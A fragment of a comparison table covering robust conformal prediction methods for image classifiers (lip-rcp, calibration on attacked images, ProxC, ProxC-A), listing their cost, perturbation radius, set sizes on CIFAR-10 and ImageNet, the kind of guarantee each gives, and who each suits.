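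| lip-rcp | 1 | Special training | 0.02–0.03 | CIFAR-10: 1.7 to 1.9 at r = 0.03; ImageNet: 111 at r = 0.02 | As VRCP | Owners who can train a new network and expect only tiny changes |
| Calibration on attacked images | 1 | Enough to simulate the attack | Any | Depends on the attack and training | None against other attacks | A known attack that will not change |
| ProxC | 51 | Outputs | 0.06–0.5 | One label or no approval | Average over images, calibration sets and noise | Users who need one stable label |
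| ProxC-A | 1 | Outputs | 0.06–0.5 | One label or no approval | As ProxC, but the label itself varies with the noise | The same users on a slower board |
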